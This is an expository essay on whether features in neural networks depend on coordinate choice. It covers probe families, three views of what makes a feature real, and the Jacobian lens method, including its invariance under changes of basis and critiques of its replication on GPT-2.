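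The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Their algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. It also fitted randomly initialized models of every size perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the largest model was fully trained.

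A test with linear maps can therefore distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, while a test with unrestricted maps may not. But the weight symmetries don't justify restricting the test to linear maps. They only require a method for the residual stream to allow every rotation, because otherwise its results would depend on the axes. The family of all continuous functions also meets this requirement, since it is stable under every rotation.

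Lee and Kondor add a second requirement, that the probes form a finite-dimensional family, meaning that each probe is a weighted sum of the same finite set of functions. They prove that the only such families stable under every invertible linear map and shift are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1. Someone still has to choose the degree, and the choice can change what a probe detects. A linear probe was at chance (50.1%) at detecting whether two hidden bits were equal, while a quadratic probe was always right.

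### Three views of what makes a feature real

On the function-only view, a feature is real only if every network that computes the same function has it. Shalizi's argument about the unit for a grandmother's face lends some support to this view, and Lee and Kondor defend a version of it for probes meant to support coordinate-independent claims. If two models behave identically, we can infer the same properties from the behaviour of either, so a good probe for one should have a counterpart for the other. They add that working with a single trained model doesn't make its coordinates part of the information it represents. This standard prevents researchers from mistaking an accident of training for information the model represents.

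The function-only view is also very strict. We can read from network A's weights that it counts its inputs, and we can confirm this by intervening. But network B computes the same function without a count, so on this view the count isn't a real feature of network A.

The implementation view accepts covariant facts about a single network. Its best argument is that interpretability usually studies a particular machine. An engineer who wants to know why this model gave a dangerous answer doesn't need every equivalent model to have reached it the same way.

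Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) describes how a model could come to have such features. If many circuits write a concept and many others read it, they face a coordination problem. It doesn't matter which direction they use, as long as they all use the same one.

Méloux and colleagues found that thousands of incompatible accounts of one network can pass the same tests, which is the main difficulty for the implementation view. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network, and point out that two formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions. This is reasonable for prediction, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a model reached an answer by reasoning about its user or by some other route, because those are competing accounts of what happened.

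On the training-history view, a coordinate-dependent fact can be informative because it is evidence of how the network formed. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used the position of outliers to narrow down which part of training caused them. In one GPT-2-sized model, the role of coordinate 275 goes back to the random initial embedding of "the". A rotated copy of that model would behave identically, but nobody could recover this history from its axes alone. The agreement between separately trained image classifiers is another example, because randomly rotating one network removes much of that agreement.

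The weakness of this view is the inference from history to meaning, because the residual stream's trained axes track concepts only slightly better than random axes do.

### The Jacobian lens

A recent method shows how the three views differ in practice. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives each token in a model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. They nudge the residual stream at one layer and calculate how the final layer changes at the same position and later ones. Averaging over positions and a thousand texts gives one matrix per layer:

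$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad v_y = J_\ell^\top u_y$$

Here $t'$ is position $t$ or a later one, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$. The lens vector $v_y$ measures how much, on average, an activation pushes the model to produce $y$ now or later. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding vectors directly to the middle layers, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity.

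Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also split each concept's average activation into a part made of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. When they removed the strongest lens directions throughout the middle layers, accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions fell to near zero, but performance on tasks such as sentiment classification hardly changed. They conclude that models have a small "workspace"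 of concepts that the models can report and reason with.

### Which of its claims survive a coordinate change

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that under an invertible matrix $M$ the lens vectors $v_y$ become $M^{-\top} v_y$, so they are reading directions. Only their dot products with activations stay the same under every $M$. Several of the experiments also measure the lengths of lens vectors or add them to activations, which requires an inner product.

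| Use of the lens | Any invertible change | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the words that an activation promotes | Same result | Same result |
| Measuring how sharply the scores peak on a few words | Same result | Same result |
| Steering by adding a lens vector | Can change | Same result |
| Swapping two words | Can change | Same result |
| Splitting an activation into lens vectors and a remainder | Can change | Same result |
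| The lens part's share of the variance | Can change | Same result |
| How strongly the next MLP amplifies lens vectors | Can change | Same result |

In a transformer with RMSNorm, the only symmetries of the residual stream are rotations, reflections and one overall rescaling, and all the claims in the table hold under them. The general matrix that Murphy and Brostow apply at a single layer is not one of these symmetries.

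Adding a lens vector directly to the stream relies on the ordinary dot product, but we could first multiply the vector by the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. Both steering vectors rotate with the stream, and the second also stays equivalent under every invertible change of basis. They generally point in different directions, and symmetry alone doesn't determine which to use. The evidence for the plain lens vector is that steering with it works.

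Someone who holds the function-only view would reject nearly all of these claims, because $J_\ell$ describes how one network gets from a middle layer to its output, and another network could compute the same outputs differently. The outputs nearly fix the lens vectors only at the final layer, where $J_\ell$ is the identity. Someone who holds the implementation view would accept the claims as facts about Claude. The claims don't support the training-history view, because the lens is defined without reference to any coordinate axis.

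The angles between lens vectors are similar across models, which is some evidence that they aren't an accident of one network. Murphy and Brostow compared these angles in 23 language models from five families. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of angles and unrelated patterns average 0, late layers of models from different families scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding vectors alone. They also fitted a rotation between pairs of models on 6,000 words and applied it to the lens vectors of 300 other words. The rotation recovered 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map. Yao and colleagues had asked for this kind of evidence when they objected to reading meaning into angles. But all these models have similar architectures and learned from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that the function requires these angles.

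### Four meanings of "privileged"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call their lens vectors "privileged", meaning that the model's components process these vectors differently from others. This sense of the word does not involve coordinate axes. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it gave no such boost to the output directions of single neurons. Some of this effect may follow from how lens vectors are defined, since multiplying by $J_\ell^\top$ favours directions to which later layers are sensitive.

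A second test compared the lens vectors with a randomly rotated copy of them, which has the same lengths and angles. Some attention heads copied the original vectors from one token position to another strongly and faithfully, but no head copied the rotated vectors comparably well. The researchers rotated only the vectors, so this wasn't a symmetry. If they had rotated the weights too, the same heads would have copied the rotated vectors just as well. The vectors are therefore special relative to the weights, which is a covariant fact.

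Sutter and colleagues use "privileged" in a different sense. Their "privileged bases hypothesis" is that individual neurons encode the information in a network. They note that most of the evidence for it is indirect, such as outliers that line up with neurons.

| Who uses the term | What is "privileged" | After rotating the residual stream and its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Elhage, Lasenby and Olah | Axes that training treats differently | The special directions no longer lie on axes |
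| Sutter and colleagues | Single neurons as carriers of information | False for single coordinates of the stream; MLP neurons don't change |
| Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues | Axes that recur in different networks and brains | The rotated coordinates no longer match |
| Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues | Directions that many components read and amplify | Still true of the rotated directions |

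Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, half the model can read a concept's direction even if that direction is not near any axis.

### The critics of the lens

One attempt to replicate this on GPT-2 small and medium failed. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers of the small model and in 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which it should have been better at. Fitting the lens on five times as many texts made little difference.

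In one variant, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens appeared to win in 7 of 11 layers. But its top prediction was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas, and the entries that were kept belonged mostly to GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. This variant also depends on the axes, because a rotated copy of GPT-2 would have different largest entries.

The failure is evidence against the idea that the Jacobian always corrects for changes between layers. It is weaker evidence about the workspace, because the test didn't intervene on any concepts, and GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well. Even in Claude, the top words in the lens rarely match the next token until the last few layers.

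Nanda, who reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation, reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and considers the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming. Nanda is more reserved about the lens itself, treating it as one of several ways to access that memory and in no sense canonical. The lens has no vector for a concept without a single-token name, and averaging over texts makes its directions noisy. Variants that use only the next token do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's benchmarks, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens.

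According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the Jacobian has no inherent significance because the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the methods overlap but found the logit lens less reliable, especially in earlier layers. Symmetry gives no reason to prefer either method, since rotating the whole residual stream leaves both sets of scores unchanged.

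Nanda also expects errors in the lens vectors to do more damage when researchers intervene than when they only read. Removing an inaccurate direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one introduces something unrelated. The coordinate analysis gives a separate reason to be more cautious about intervening, because every intervention with the lens requires an inner product and reading with it does not.
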